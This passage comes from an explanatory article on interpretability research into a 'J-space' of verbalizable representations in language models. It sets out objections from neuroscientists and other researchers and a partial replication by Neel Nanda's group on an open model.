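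The J-space has this role only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. About 25 directions are typically active at once, but many of them are near-synonyms. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them across all the layers and only one or two in any single layer.

### Objections and a partial replication

Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions across units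 that also carry other information. The brain's workspace also sustains its activity through feedback loops. A transformer lacks these within a single pass, although its successive layers and tokens may partly substitute for them.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of the input codes for two countries. In early layers the activity followed the proportions of the mixture, but from the start of the workspace it settled near the pattern for one country or the other. This resembles ignition in form, but it is unclear whether it involves the same kind of competition. None of these experiments compares the model with brain recordings, so they show a similarity in function, not in tuning or geometry.

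Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but are not yet convinced that these form a single workspace. Each direction might become accessible through a separate mechanism and have little influence on the others. The directions' wide influence might also result partly from the method, which selects directions with large effects. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by evidence of shared mechanisms that control what enters the workspace, but nobody has described such mechanisms yet.

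Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, and two junior colleagues tested the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They found a weak but positive effect on verbal reports and a less clear division into layers. Their tests of planned rhymes and step-by-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or the experiments contained mistakes.

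In the questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This weakens the evidence for silent reasoning in Qwen, since the directions for France and Paris may simply be related. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which argues against this explanation. Nanda concludes that models have a space for intermediate results, but he is not convinced of every detail that Gurnee and colleagues report about it.

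The J-space as a whole is therefore more securely identified than many of its contents. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret the readings at some positions, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name or content they failed to recognise. The model's vocabulary also limits what the method can name. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Suppressing the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun. An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase, so the basic method could not have named the feature in a model with only English tokens.
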